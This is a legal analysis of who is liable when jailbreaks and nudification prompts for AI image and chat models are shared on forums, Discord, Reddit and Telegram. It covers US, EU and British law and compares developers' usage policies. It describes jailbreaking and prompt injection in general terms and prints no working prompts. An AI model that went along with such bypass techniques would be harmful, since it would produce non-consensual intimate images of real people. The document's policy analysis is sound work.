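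All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service for that purpose. A plaintiff can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little about it is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, thinks the ruling seems to discard a roughly fifty-year-old standard under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough.

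Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but wanted a narrower ruling. She would have kept other forms of secondary liability, including aiding and abetting. On her reading of the common law, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. Cox knew too little to be liable on that basis, because a notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who might be anyone in a household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

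An AI developer knows much more than Cox did. It has an account for each customer and, if it keeps and checks its records, can see the photograph, the request and the finished picture. Justice Sotomayor's reasoning would therefore protect a developer much less than an internet provider. Justice Thomas's rule would protect both, because a general image editor has plenty of lawful uses and a developer that forbids nudification isn't inducing it.

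*Cox* is a copyright case, though, so it binds courts directly when users jailbreak a model to copy films or songs. A person whose picture a user has altered would more likely sue under state law on privacy, negligence or defective products, and state courts need not adopt the *Cox* rule in those cases. In many states, aiding-and-abetting liability covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial help to a wrongdoer. Federal decisions lean the same way as *Cox*. In June 2026, for example, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to allow aiding-and-abetting suits against the technology company Cisco and its executives under two laws on human rights abuses, but it based that result on those particular laws.

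Even in copyright, *Cox* left vicarious liability unchanged. A company can be vicariously liable if it profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it did not intend the infringement. The lower court had found Cox not vicariously liable because it gained no direct financial benefit from piracy. A developer that charges for each image and can inspect each request looks more likely to be liable.

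### When posting a technique loses First Amendment protection

The First Amendment restrains governments and courts, not companies, so a developer may delete whatever it likes from its own server. Free speech law matters when a prosecutor charges someone for posting a technique, a victim sues that person, or a legislature wants to make hosts remove techniques.

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that a state may punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A prompt posted on Reddit will rarely meet the imminence requirement, because readers may not find it until weeks later.

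United States law treats instructions for a crime differently from advocacy of it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, for aiding and abetting. The hired killer had followed the book closely. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because the First Amendment does not protect detailed instructions supplied with the intention of helping people commit murder. The publisher settled before trial.

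The facts of *Rice* limit its support for punishing jailbreak posts. To get an early ruling, the publisher had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book. People who post jailbreaks will rarely concede such intent, and the court suggested that merely foreseeing misuse might not be enough. The book also explained how to kill, while a jailbreak for weapons questions is a step further from the harm, because the reader still has to get usable instructions out of the model and then act on them.

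The context of a post therefore matters as much as the wording of the technique. The statement "This filter fails on photographs of real people" is almost certainly protected. A working prompt posted without comment is probably protected in most cases, though this is less certain because a reader can paste it into a model and run it. The same prompt, sent to someone who has just asked how to undress a named classmate, looks like intentional help with a particular act. The Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Hansen* (2023) that speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act has no protection.

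Even then, someone has to identify the unlawful act that a prompt assists. Making a sexual image of a child is a federal crime. For an image of an adult, the main federal offence is publishing it, so a prompt that only helps to make one may not assist a federal crime, though state law may differ.

### Newer statutes

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, comes closest to regulating these communities. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI forgeries. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that mainly carry users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. A developer's public forum or image gallery could count as such a platform. The removal duty covers only images, so if a member posts a nudification prompt with a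 sample result, the person shown can have the image removed but has no right under the Act to have the prompt removed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a jailbreak posted on a forum is not such an incident by itself. A developer can face penalties for failing to follow its published plan, so one that promised in its plan to monitor public forums for weapons jailbreaks would have to do so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, works in a similar way, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Neither statute itself requires developers to moderate their own user communities or monitor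 those run by others.

Some state laws address the tools more directly. Minnesota has passed a law against nudification apps. Masnick and Gellis report in *amy klobuchar* that a judge refused xAI's last-minute request to block the law before it took effect in August 2026.

### The nudification prompt in the four places

Suppose again that a user posts the prompt on the developer's Discord server, a marketplace, a subreddit and a private Telegram group, and that the developer has done nothing to invite it.

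Section 230 probably defeats any claim against the developer over the post on the Discord server, even if a moderator read it and left it up. The developer did not publish the post on the marketplace or the subreddit, so there is hardly any basis for a claim against it there. It has no legal duty to search either site, buy the listing or ask for its removal. Section 230 also protects the marketplace, Reddit and Reddit's volunteer moderators, who count as users of the service.

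The Telegram group is legally the most interesting case if its members use a bot that resells the developer's model. The bot's operator faces serious legal risk under almost any theory, because a service with no real purpose except undressing people is clearly tailored to wrongdoing. The developer is the operator's supplier and at first sees only a busy customer. If a journalist tells the developer which account belongs to the bot, with proof of what it sells, and the developer keeps taking the money, it does so knowing who the wrongdoer is and what the service is for. Cox did not know this about its subscribers. The *Cox* majority's rule would still protect the developer if a court extended it beyond copyright, but under ordinary aiding-and-abetting law a jury might well hold the developer liable, much like the company that kept mailing morphine.

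Wherever the prompt appeared, the victim's best claim is that the developer's own model made the picture and that the developer was careless with its safeguards. The post is mainly evidence of what the developer knew and when. A prompt that stayed on the official server for weeks is better evidence than one from a closed group that no employee could see.

### If staff praise the post

If a community manager replies to the prompt with "brilliant, keep these coming", the developer's liability for the post itself may change surprisingly little. In *Jones*, the website's owner picked which gossip to publish and added mocking comments. A jury awarded the victim $38,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages, but the appeals court reversed (Justia, *Jones v. Dirty World Entm't*, 2014). It rejected the argument that a site adopts a user's statement by commenting on it afterwards. It also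 declined to treat encouragement of later posts as "development", since that would undermine Section 230 (quoted in Techdirt, *Phew*).

The manager's own words are different because no user provided them. A lawyer suing over the pictures could use them to show that the company wanted people to undress strangers, which would undercut its defence that it merely ran a neutral service. One reply by a junior employee might not prove what the company intended, particularly if the manager was admiring a clever find and the developer blocked the wording the same day. A prize for the month's best nudification prompt would be far harder to explain. Paying for prompts in order to use them would also put the developer in a position close to Accusearch's. Paying researchers to report flaws privately is quite different, because the purpose is to fix them.

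If the company advertises the forbidden use, most of its defences fail. An advertisement promising to undress anyone in a photo is the company's own speech, so Section 230 doesn't cover it. It is also the kind of active encouragement that made the *Grokster* companies liable, and if the case were about copyright, it would meet even the strict standard set by the *Cox* majority. A ban on nudification in the terms of service would not help the company much.

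### Whether moderating raises the risk

Company lawyers sometimes worry that moderating a forum gives the company knowledge that makes it liable. Before 1996, the Prodigy ruling made this a good reason not to moderate. Section 230 removed most of the legal risk for posts, and automated moderation doesn't seem to bring it back. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that a platform keeps its protection when it moderates with generative AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts*.

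Moderation can also help show that a company didn't want the abuse. The *Cox* majority counted Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations as evidence against inducement, even though Cox cut off few people.

Moderating a forum still carries some legal risk. Once a moderator finds a prompt that works, the developer knows about it, and that knowledge could count against it in a suit over pictures the model makes later. Federal law requires an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearinghouse, but does not require the service to search for it. Promises also carry risk. The Congressional Research Service observes that plaintiffs have had more success against hosts when suing over a broken promise, so a moderator who tells a victim that a post will be gone by Friday should make sure that it is. General forum rules are safer. In *Bouck*,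 for example, the judge read Meta's terms as imposing duties on users, not as a promise by Meta to stop fraud.

Avoiding knowledge of misuse is a weak defence. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that no person had noticed the fraud because software had reviewed the advertisements. The judge called this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman criticises the judge for giving too little attention to when a machine can "know" something, and other courts may disagree with the ruling. But a developer that runs a filter over every request would be unwise to rely on the argument that it didn't know about the misuse.

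Moderating an official community probably lowers a developer's legal risk if the developer acts on what it finds. The greater risk comes from reading a post about a misuse technique, leaving the model unfixed and continuing to serve the people who use the technique.

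## What European Union and British law requires

A host in the European Union or Britain is protected from liability for illegal posts only if it removes them promptly once it knows about them. In the United States, by contrast, a developer that reads a nudification prompt on its own server and leaves it up is usually not liable for the post. The EU and Britain have also begun to regulate the AI tools that make nudified images. These newer laws probably matter more to developers than the hosting rules, because a prompt is only text and may not be illegal.

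### Hosting users' posts in the EU

The main EU law on users' posts is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). It also covers foreign companies that have many users in the EU or aim their services at people there. Keller and Barata, in *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, say it creates both immunities and obligations, many of which apply only to particular kinds of service.

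Under the hosting exemption, a host is not liable for a user's illegal post if it does not know about the post, or if it acts "expeditiously" to remove it after finding out. A general awareness that some members post illegal things doesn't count as knowledge, but a precise report or a discovery by the host's own staff can. Recommending posts according to users' interests does not by itself prove that the host knew what was in them, so on this point the operator of an in-product store faces less legal risk in the EU than before an American court that follows *Anderson v. TikTok*.

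A host that loses the exemption is liable to a victim only if some other EU or national rule holds it responsible. A court can order even an exempt host to take a post down.

A host also loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge or control of the material, or if it deliberately works with a user to do something illegal. A community manager's praise for the nudification prompt may change little in the United States, but in the EU it would show that the company had read the post and, if the prompt was illegal, should already have been removing it. A marketplace that sets its sellers' prices also risks a court finding that the sellers act under its control.

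EU law forbids imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what users post or to look for illegal activity. A host that chooses to look keeps its exemption from liability, provided it does so diligently and in good faith. But it then knows about whatever it finds, so a developer that reads its forum and is slow to act faces more risk under the hosting rules than one that never reads it.

### Reports, reasons and very large platforms

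Every host must give people an electronic way to report illegal content, a procedure known as notice and action. The person reporting explains why the content is illegal and where it is. The host must decide carefully and tell that person the result. A report counts as giving the host knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, which is an obstacle for anyone reporting a bare prompt.

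The host must also give reasons to the user whose post it removes, even if it relied only on its own rules. "Online platforms", meaning hosts that spread users' posts to the public, must also consider complaints about removals and suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover are exempt from most of these extra duties. If a large developer removes a forum member's post about a broken filter, the member is entitled to an explanation and can contest the decision. This partly addresses the worry that developers will delete embarrassing posts and give safety as the reason.

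Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the heaviest duties once the European Commission designates them as very large. They must assess every year how their service contributes to risks such as illegal content and gender-based violence, reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and give data to qualified researchers. As of 2025 the Commission had designated X, Facebook and Instagram, but not Reddit, Telegram or Discord.

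The heaviest duties therefore miss many of the places where people develop misuse techniques. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh of the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch writes that tips for misusing general-purpose chatbots are on Reddit, while nudification tools are easy to find on Telegram and Discord. The very large platforms then bring the tools to a wider audience, partly through paid advertising. In June 2025, AlgorithmWatch asked X for data to help detect such posts. X refused, saying the request had not shown a link to the risks listed in the law. Apple's and Google's app stores gave access fairly readily. At the end of 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including failing to give researchers access to public data.

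| Where the post is | Who hosts it | What the host owes under the Digital Services Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A forum on the developer's website | The developer | Notice and action, plus the platform duties unless the firm is small |
| The developer's Discord server | Discord | The same, with the developer as moderator |
| A subreddit | Reddit | The same, with volunteers as moderators |
| A public Telegram channel | Telegram | Notice and action, plus the platform duties |
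| A private Telegram group | Telegram | Notice and action at most |

The platform duties don't cover the comments under a newspaper article, and a developer might argue that its forum is likewise a minor feature of its AI product. This argument works only if users cannot, for technical reasons, use the feature without the main product, so a gallery built into an image editor might qualify but an ordinary forum wouldn't.

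The Discord server is harder to classify because Discord stores the posts, which makes it the host, while the developer is a customer who can delete them. The European Parliament and Council expect moderators of closed groups to help stop illegal content "in accordance with the applicable law", which leaves their liability largely to each country. France convicted a politician who had left up other people's hateful comments on his public Facebook wall, and the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, upheld the conviction in *Sanchez v. France* (2023).

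A server is public if software admits everyone who registers, even if members must link an account. It stops being public when a person decides whom to let in, as in an invitation-only group.

### A method without an illegal image

The Digital Services Act's definition of "illegal content" includes information in any form that is illegal because it relates to an illegal activity, product or service. Another EU or national law must make the information illegal, so a video of a crime isn't illegal content merely because it shows one.

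An advertisement for a Telegram nudification bot is probably illegal content because it offers a service that EU law now prohibits. A picture of an undressed classmate is illegal content wherever national law forbids sharing it. It is lawful nearly everywhere to say that a filter fails on photographs of real people.

The working prompt falls in between, because no EU law specifically forbids posting one and its legality depends on national rules about helping someone commit a crime. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making and publishing sexual deepfakes by June 2027, which should make those rules more uniform. Until then, a moderator in one country may have to remove a prompt that a moderator in another could lawfully leave up. Most developers will presumably avoid the question by banning such prompts in their own rules.

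### What the AI Act asks after release

The AI Act regulates the company that supplies the model. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing it on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test how well they resist attack, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Posting a jailbreak on Reddit is not in itself a serious incident, but an injury that results from it could be.

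A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. In its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to keep monitoring a model after release. The chapter's examples of suitable methods include watching public forums and social media for patterns of use, as well as bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and collecting information about breaches of the developer's usage rules. A signatory must consider these examples but need not adopt each one, so the code does not require it to read the forums that succeeded r/ChatGPTJailbreak. The code is still unusual in naming the second of the five duties, watching other people's spaces.

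Signatories make firmer commitments to outside researchers under the chapter. They agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree to a research safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban these evaluators for good-faith testing that follows stated rules. Evaluators must not, for instance, misuse customers' data or deliberately disrupt the service. Signatories can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

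Both promises have limits. The safe harbour protects evaluators whom the developer has accepted under its published criteria, so it leaves out hobbyists who happen to find a jailbreak. The risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. A forum thread on getting help with a pathogen is clearly relevant to these risks, but a nudification prompt may not be, unless the developer identifies such abuse as a further systemic risk.

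### The EU nudification ban

A separate part of the AI Act now bans nudification tools. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as announced in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The amending law that introduced it had been in force since 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026).

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reproduces the text. It prohibits supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that makes child sexual abuse material. Two kinds of supplier break the rule:

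- One whose system is intended to make such material.
- One whose system makes it as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and lacks adequate safeguards.

A business that uses somebody else's system breaks the rule only if its purpose is to make the material. The Act's general definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for private purposes, so a teenager who uses AI to make a fake nude image of a classmate falls under national criminal law instead.

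The measure is an outright ban on bots made only for the prohibited abuse, but it works more like a demanding safety standard for general image editors. Michael McNamara, one of the negotiators, used the term "outright ban" for the measure as a whole in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the abuse, allow for foreseeable misuse and "correct observed or reported misuse". *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of what suppliers need.

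The phrase about observed or reported misuse comes close to turning the third of the five duties, fixing the system when a technique appears, into law. A prompt that gets the system to undress people on most attempts is good evidence that the outcome is reproducible and needs no technical modification, whether the prompt was posted on the developer's server or in someone else's Telegram group. This wording does not require the developer to search for such posts, but ignoring a report of one, or having no way to receive reports, would be legally risky.

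The law is less clear about how good the safeguards must be. Bengio and colleagues found that no safeguard is fully reliable, so a regulator that read "reliably" strictly could find almost any image editor in breach. But the law requires only "reasonable and adequate" measures, which suggests that a single new jailbreak wouldn't prove a violation. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Regulators will also have to decide what counts as a "significant technical modification" when a model's weights are released, because users can change what such a model produces by loading a small add-on file called a model adapter.

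The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, Jarovsky explains, it is the lower of the two, so a bot operator with a turnover of €1 million could owe at most €70,000. A fine that small may not deter an operator who is also hard to find. On 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. That was too early to judge the law, but large developers with offices and lawyers in Europe will probably comply first.

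### The British Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers "user-to-user services", where one user can come across what another has posted. Reddit, Discord and Telegram's public channels qualify, as does a forum on a developer's own website, and small firms get no general exemption. Responsibility under the Act falls on the provider, meaning whoever controls who can use the service, which for a Discord server is most naturally Discord.

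Providers must assess the risk of illegal content, give users a way to report it, and take it down swiftly when they learn of it. These duties resemble the EU's approach, but the Act also contains a list of "priority" offences. Hanson and Levitt (2026), two ministers explaining planned changes to the law in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, write that platforms must take measures to prevent users from encountering content that involves these offences, rather than wait for a report. In January 2026 the government announced that it intended to add two offences to the list: creating a fake intimate image of an adult, and asking someone else to create one.

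Both offences came into force on 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026). The offence of asking matters for communities because some members post a photograph and a request instead of learning a technique. That post can now be criminal even if nobody answers it. The offence of asking does not cover a prompt shared with no photograph and no request.

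Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a provider up to 10% of its global revenue. In November 2026, it proposed stricter rules on child sexual abuse material, including AI-made material, as IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reported. Certain services must also report this material to the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*.

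The Act covers user communities more clearly than chatbots. A model that answers one person in private is not clearly a user-to-user service, even if that person pasted in a jailbreak from Reddit. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, therefore want Parliament to extend the Act to all chatbots. They also propose a crime of "dangerous deployment" for companies that release a risky chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. They object to how developers treat abusive output as a user's breach of the rules when the model could have refused.

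### British offences aimed at tools and instructions

Parliament has already applied a similar standard to nudification tools. Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would consider the thing to be for that use, so prosecutors don't have to prove what the maker privately intended. The accused has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the thing on someone without consent.

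The definitions could cover more than apps. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", and a generator includes something that facilitates the creation of an image. Read literally, these definitions cover a prompt written to make an image model undress people. A defendant would reply that a prompt generates nothing by itself and that Parliament had software in mind. The literal reading seems at least arguable, and until a court decides, anyone who posts such a prompt from England takes a legal risk. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), issued in October, gives police non-statutory guidance on the offence.

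Hosts have a conditional exemption similar to the EU's. A company that stores a user's material does not commit the offence if it didn't know the material was a generator and removed it promptly after finding out. Company directors can be personally guilty if they consented to or connived in the offence.

For AI images of child abuse, British law goes further and targets the guidance itself. Since 2015 it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess an item containing advice about sexually abusing children, but the definition left out most AI-made images. In March 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child abuse material, found a guide to making such images with a mainstream model, and offenders were sharing the guide widely on dark web forums. In May it found another, on building models from existing abuse images. The government's factsheet on the *Crime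 and Policing Act 2026* (2026) cites these guides as background to its decision to extend the offence.

Under the extended offence, possessing the guide is a crime even if the owner never makes an image or shows the guide to anyone. In the Scottish version, which the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) sets out in full, a person can defend themselves by proving a legitimate reason for having the guide. A developer that keeps a copy of a post to block the technique it describes would want to record its reasons carefully.

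The same Act creates two related crimes. The first is making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to produce child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The government states in the factsheet that this will not criminalise AI developers, since it targets offenders who optimise models for abuse. The second is running or moderating an online service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse, punishable by up to ten years. Because the crime requires intention, a moderator who merely misses a post would not be guilty. As of August 2026, neither crime was in force, nor was the extension of the guidance offence.

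### The same prompt under European and British law

Suppose once more that a user posts the nudification prompt on the developer's Discord server, a marketplace, a subreddit and a private Telegram group.

Suppose a moderator on the Discord server reads the post. If the prompt is illegal under the relevant national law, Discord must act once it learns of the post. The developer's legal position as moderator varies by country, but its position as supplier of the image editor is clearer. It has now observed misuse, and the EU ban requires safeguards that correct such misuse. If the developer ran the forum on its own website, it would also be the host, and it could lose both the EU and British exemptions by leaving the post up.

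The marketplace and Reddit have the hosting duties for the next two posts. Anyone, including the developer, can report the listing or the post. Neither EU nor British law requires the developer to search for them, unless its commitments under the code of practice lead it to do so. In England, the listing may count as an offer to supply a generator, which would give the marketplace a strong reason to remove it as soon as it learns of it.

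Reports are unlikely in the private Telegram group because every reader is a member. But the bot's operator violates the EU ban by supplying a system with a forbidden purpose, and any reasonable person in England would call the service a generator. In England and Wales, the customer who uploads the photograph commits a crime by making the picture, even if no one else sees it.

The liability of the developer behind the bot is less certain. The EU ban applies to AI systems, and a model that the developer supplies for other companies' software may not count as one. The British offence does not depend on that distinction. If a journalist sends the developer proof of what the bot sells, and the developer keeps supplying the bot, a jury could find that a reasonable person would regard the service as supplied for nudification. The developer would then have to prove that it took all reasonable steps.

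In the United States, the *Cox* majority's intent test would protect the same developer if courts applied it outside copyright, though ordinary aiding-and-abetting law might not. European and British law put less weight on the developer's intent and more on what it did after someone told it about the misuse.

This makes it much riskier for a developer to ignore a report, but it also gives hosts a reason to delete anything that looks doubtful. They are likely to delete a working prompt that a researcher posts to prove that a filter fails. The British nudification offence has defences for preventing or investigating crime and for the work of Ofcom and the intelligence agencies, but none specifically for independent security researchers.

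## What developers' own rules say

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all forbid users from bypassing their safeguards, but their rules on showing other people how to do it are less consistent. Someone who copies a jailbreak from one subreddit to another without running it breaks Anthropic's rules in some cases but probably doesn't break OpenAI's.

The law leaves many decisions to developers' own rules. A developer can suspend a customer without a judge's permission, even for a post that no court would punish.

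### The documents and their dates

Each company sets out its rules in a contract, which people accept by using the service, and a usage policy that the contract makes binding. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026, and its current usage policies took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* dates from 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. The policy supplements Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Google's customers accept its *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 30 July, and its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also covers its AI products.

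xAI has changed its name twice this year. It became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. In October, Elon Musk announced that it would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. The new name appears on both SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective 14 August, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which the company last updated on 27 October.

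| Company | Bypassing safeguards | Sharing a technique | Posts on other platforms | Exception for research | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Forbidden | No general ban | Covered only if the person also used the model | Approved partners, case by case | Loss of access or "other penalties" |
| Anthropic | Forbidden; names jailbreaking | Forbidden if it helps someone misuse the service in certain listed ways | Covered on the same condition | With prior authorisation | From a warning up to termination |
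| Google | Forbidden; names jailbreaking | Forbids "distributing" content that helps people get round safety filters | Unclear | Google's own testing programmes; other exceptions possible | Limits on AI products or the whole Google account |
| SpaceXSI | Forbidden; names jailbreaking | Forbids using the service to help others break the rules | Covers services that encourage violations | Official red team or written consent | Suspension or termination |

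### Finding, copying and using a jailbreak

A jailbreak posted on Reddit might involve three people: its author, a reader who pastes it into the model, and someone who reposts it elsewhere without trying it.

Someone who writes and posts a jailbreak has almost certainly tested it on the developer's model first. That test breaks all four companies' rules, wherever the post later appears. A ban on using techniques therefore covers most people who discover them, including those who post only in private Telegram groups, though to enforce it the developer still has to match a username to a customer account. Readers who run the prompt break the same rules.

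Whether a developer's rules cover someone who copies a misuse technique from one Reddit thread to another depends on the company. OpenAI's usage policies list things that people "cannot use our services for", and copying text between threads doesn't use OpenAI's services. The company's contract does forbid helping other people, but only with reverse engineering, which means working out how the software is built. To protect its business, OpenAI wrote a broader ban on using its models to train a competitor, which also covers work done for somebody else.

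Anthropic's rules cover more of what someone might do with a copied prompt. Its consumer terms forbid people to "access or use, or help another person to access or use" its services in nine listed ways, including to break the law, deceive people or violate someone's privacy. A person can give that help without opening Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, so reposting a prompt that gets Claude to write convincing scam emails would break the terms. Reposting one that merely makes Claude swear doesn't obviously break them, because the ban on bypassing protective measures is in a separate sentence that doesn't mention helping others.

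A much vaguer item on Anthropic's list covers conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it or anyone else to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, it would let Anthropic suspend someone for helping others get embarrassing but harmless answers. This conflict of interest makes people suspicious when a company polices talk about its own products. The wording doesn't prove that Anthropic has ever used the clause this way, but a narrower clause would remove the doubt.

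Google comes closest to banning the act of sharing. Its generative AI policy prohibits "generating or distributing content" that helps people circumvent safety filters, but it applies only to a person's "interactions with generative AI" in Google's products. The policy plainly covers a user who posts a jailbreak written by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Google would have trouble applying it to someone who has never used Gemini and reposts a jailbreak from Reddit, because that repost is hard to call an interaction with Google's AI.

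SpaceXSI forbids people to use its services to "help another person engage in, or promote" anything that breaks its acceptable use policy. The rule therefore applies only to helpers who are using the service. Someone who tests misuse prompts on Grok to publish them breaks it, but someone who only reposts those prompts probably doesn't.

Developers probably lose little by leaving this gap. Their rules already cover people who discover or use a technique, and suspending someone who copies it but doesn't use the model would have little effect. A flat ban on sharing would also apply to a journalist who quotes a jailbreak in an article, or a researcher who publishes one after the developer has fixed it.

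Some of the rules also protect other companies' models. Anthropic forbids using Claude to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", so a person who asks Claude to write a jailbreak for Grok breaks Anthropic's rules as well as SpaceXSI's. Google's ban on compromising security similarly covers "others'" services, and both companies can enforce these rules without a complaint from the company targeted.

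### Curiosity and testing

Developers that strictly enforced a ban on bypassing safeguards could punish many ordinary customers, such as the quarter or more of Grosse and Ebert's respondents who had kept trying after a refusal. Anthropic partly addresses this by stating that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". It forbids bypassing a safeguard "intentionally", which should spare a novelist who rewords a request for a gory scene because the first refusal looked like a mistake. The line between rewording and jailbreaking is still vague.

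Developers' written rules are strict for people who test safeguards on purpose. In 2023 an OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company wanted people to push the limits of its models, but OpenAI now bans "unsolicited safety testing" in the same list as weapons development and harassment. Google exempts its own testing programmes, and its generative AI policy adds that the company "may make exceptions" for scientific or educational work, so researchers can argue for an exception but have no assurance of getting one. An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* required only that testers outside its official red team, the people it appoints to attack its models, have the company's "official blessing". SpaceXSI now requires "official written consent", which is clearer for both sides but slower to get.

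Most of these exceptions require the tester to get permission in advance, so a hobbyist who discovers a jailbreak by accident and reports it has usually already broken the rules.

### The official forum

A developer can delete a post from its own server without any of these contracts. They matter when the developer also wants to cut off the poster's access to the model.

OpenAI's terms apply to ChatGPT, its other services for individuals and their "associated software applications and websites". A forum on OpenAI's own website could count as an associated website. A Discord server fits that description less well because Discord owns the software. OpenAI can use a member's linked account to identify who posted a jailbreak there. But if the member only copied it from Reddit, they may not have broken any rule about using ChatGPT.

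Developers can easily fix this. OpenAI requires its users to follow "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies we make available to you". SpaceXSI's contract has nearly the same words, and Anthropic's covers guidelines that it posts on its services. A developer whose forum rules forbid posting working techniques could argue that someone who posts one has broken the main contract too. It would be fairer to state this in the forum rules, so that members know a post can have consequences beyond removal from the server.

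The contracts let companies remove posts but don't require them to. Under its terms, Google "reserve[s] the right" to take down content that breaks its rules or could harm users or other people. This covers more than AI products, because Google also hosts what its customers write. If someone kept a public list of working jailbreaks in a Google document, Google could remove it, even if all the jailbreaks were for other companies' models.

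### X's terms of January 2026

The social network X announced new terms on 16 December 2025, and they took effect on 15 January 2026. X told users in *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it had added "prohibitions against interfering with the services", but did not mention jailbreaks. According to PiunikaWeb, a well-known jailbreaker who posts as Pliny the Liberator spotted the more specific wording in the terms themselves.

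CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* compares X's 2024 terms with its new ones, which ban attempts to bypass X's controls, "including through 'jailbreaking', 'prompt engineering or injection'". The 2024 terms had no such clause. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or a post, so that the system follows them. Prompt engineering usually means wording a request carefully. Because the clause concerns attempts to bypass controls, it shouldn't affect someone who does this when asking Grok an ordinary question.

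The clause covers attempts, so a user can break it even if the jailbreak fails. It protects X's own controls, so a post on X explaining how to jailbreak ChatGPT seems to fall outside it. Posting a technique for Grok is a less clear case. Elsewhere in the same terms, X does address people who help others, claiming damages from anyone who "induces or knowingly facilitates" the mass collection of posts. The jailbreaking clause that CryptoSlate quotes has no similar wording, so X would have to argue that publishing a jailbreak is itself an attempt to bypass its controls.

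A second change may matter more to victims. X made users responsible for their "inputs, prompts, outputs", where the old terms had referred only to content that users provide. If a user gets Grok to undress a stranger in an image, the terms treat the image as the user's responsibility, even though Grok generated it. McGlynn and colleagues object to shifting blame onto users in this way. The clause can't bind a stranger who never agreed to it, and it doesn't change what regulators can require of the company. But the victim may well have an X account, and X could then try to apply the terms' liability cap of $100 per covered dispute.

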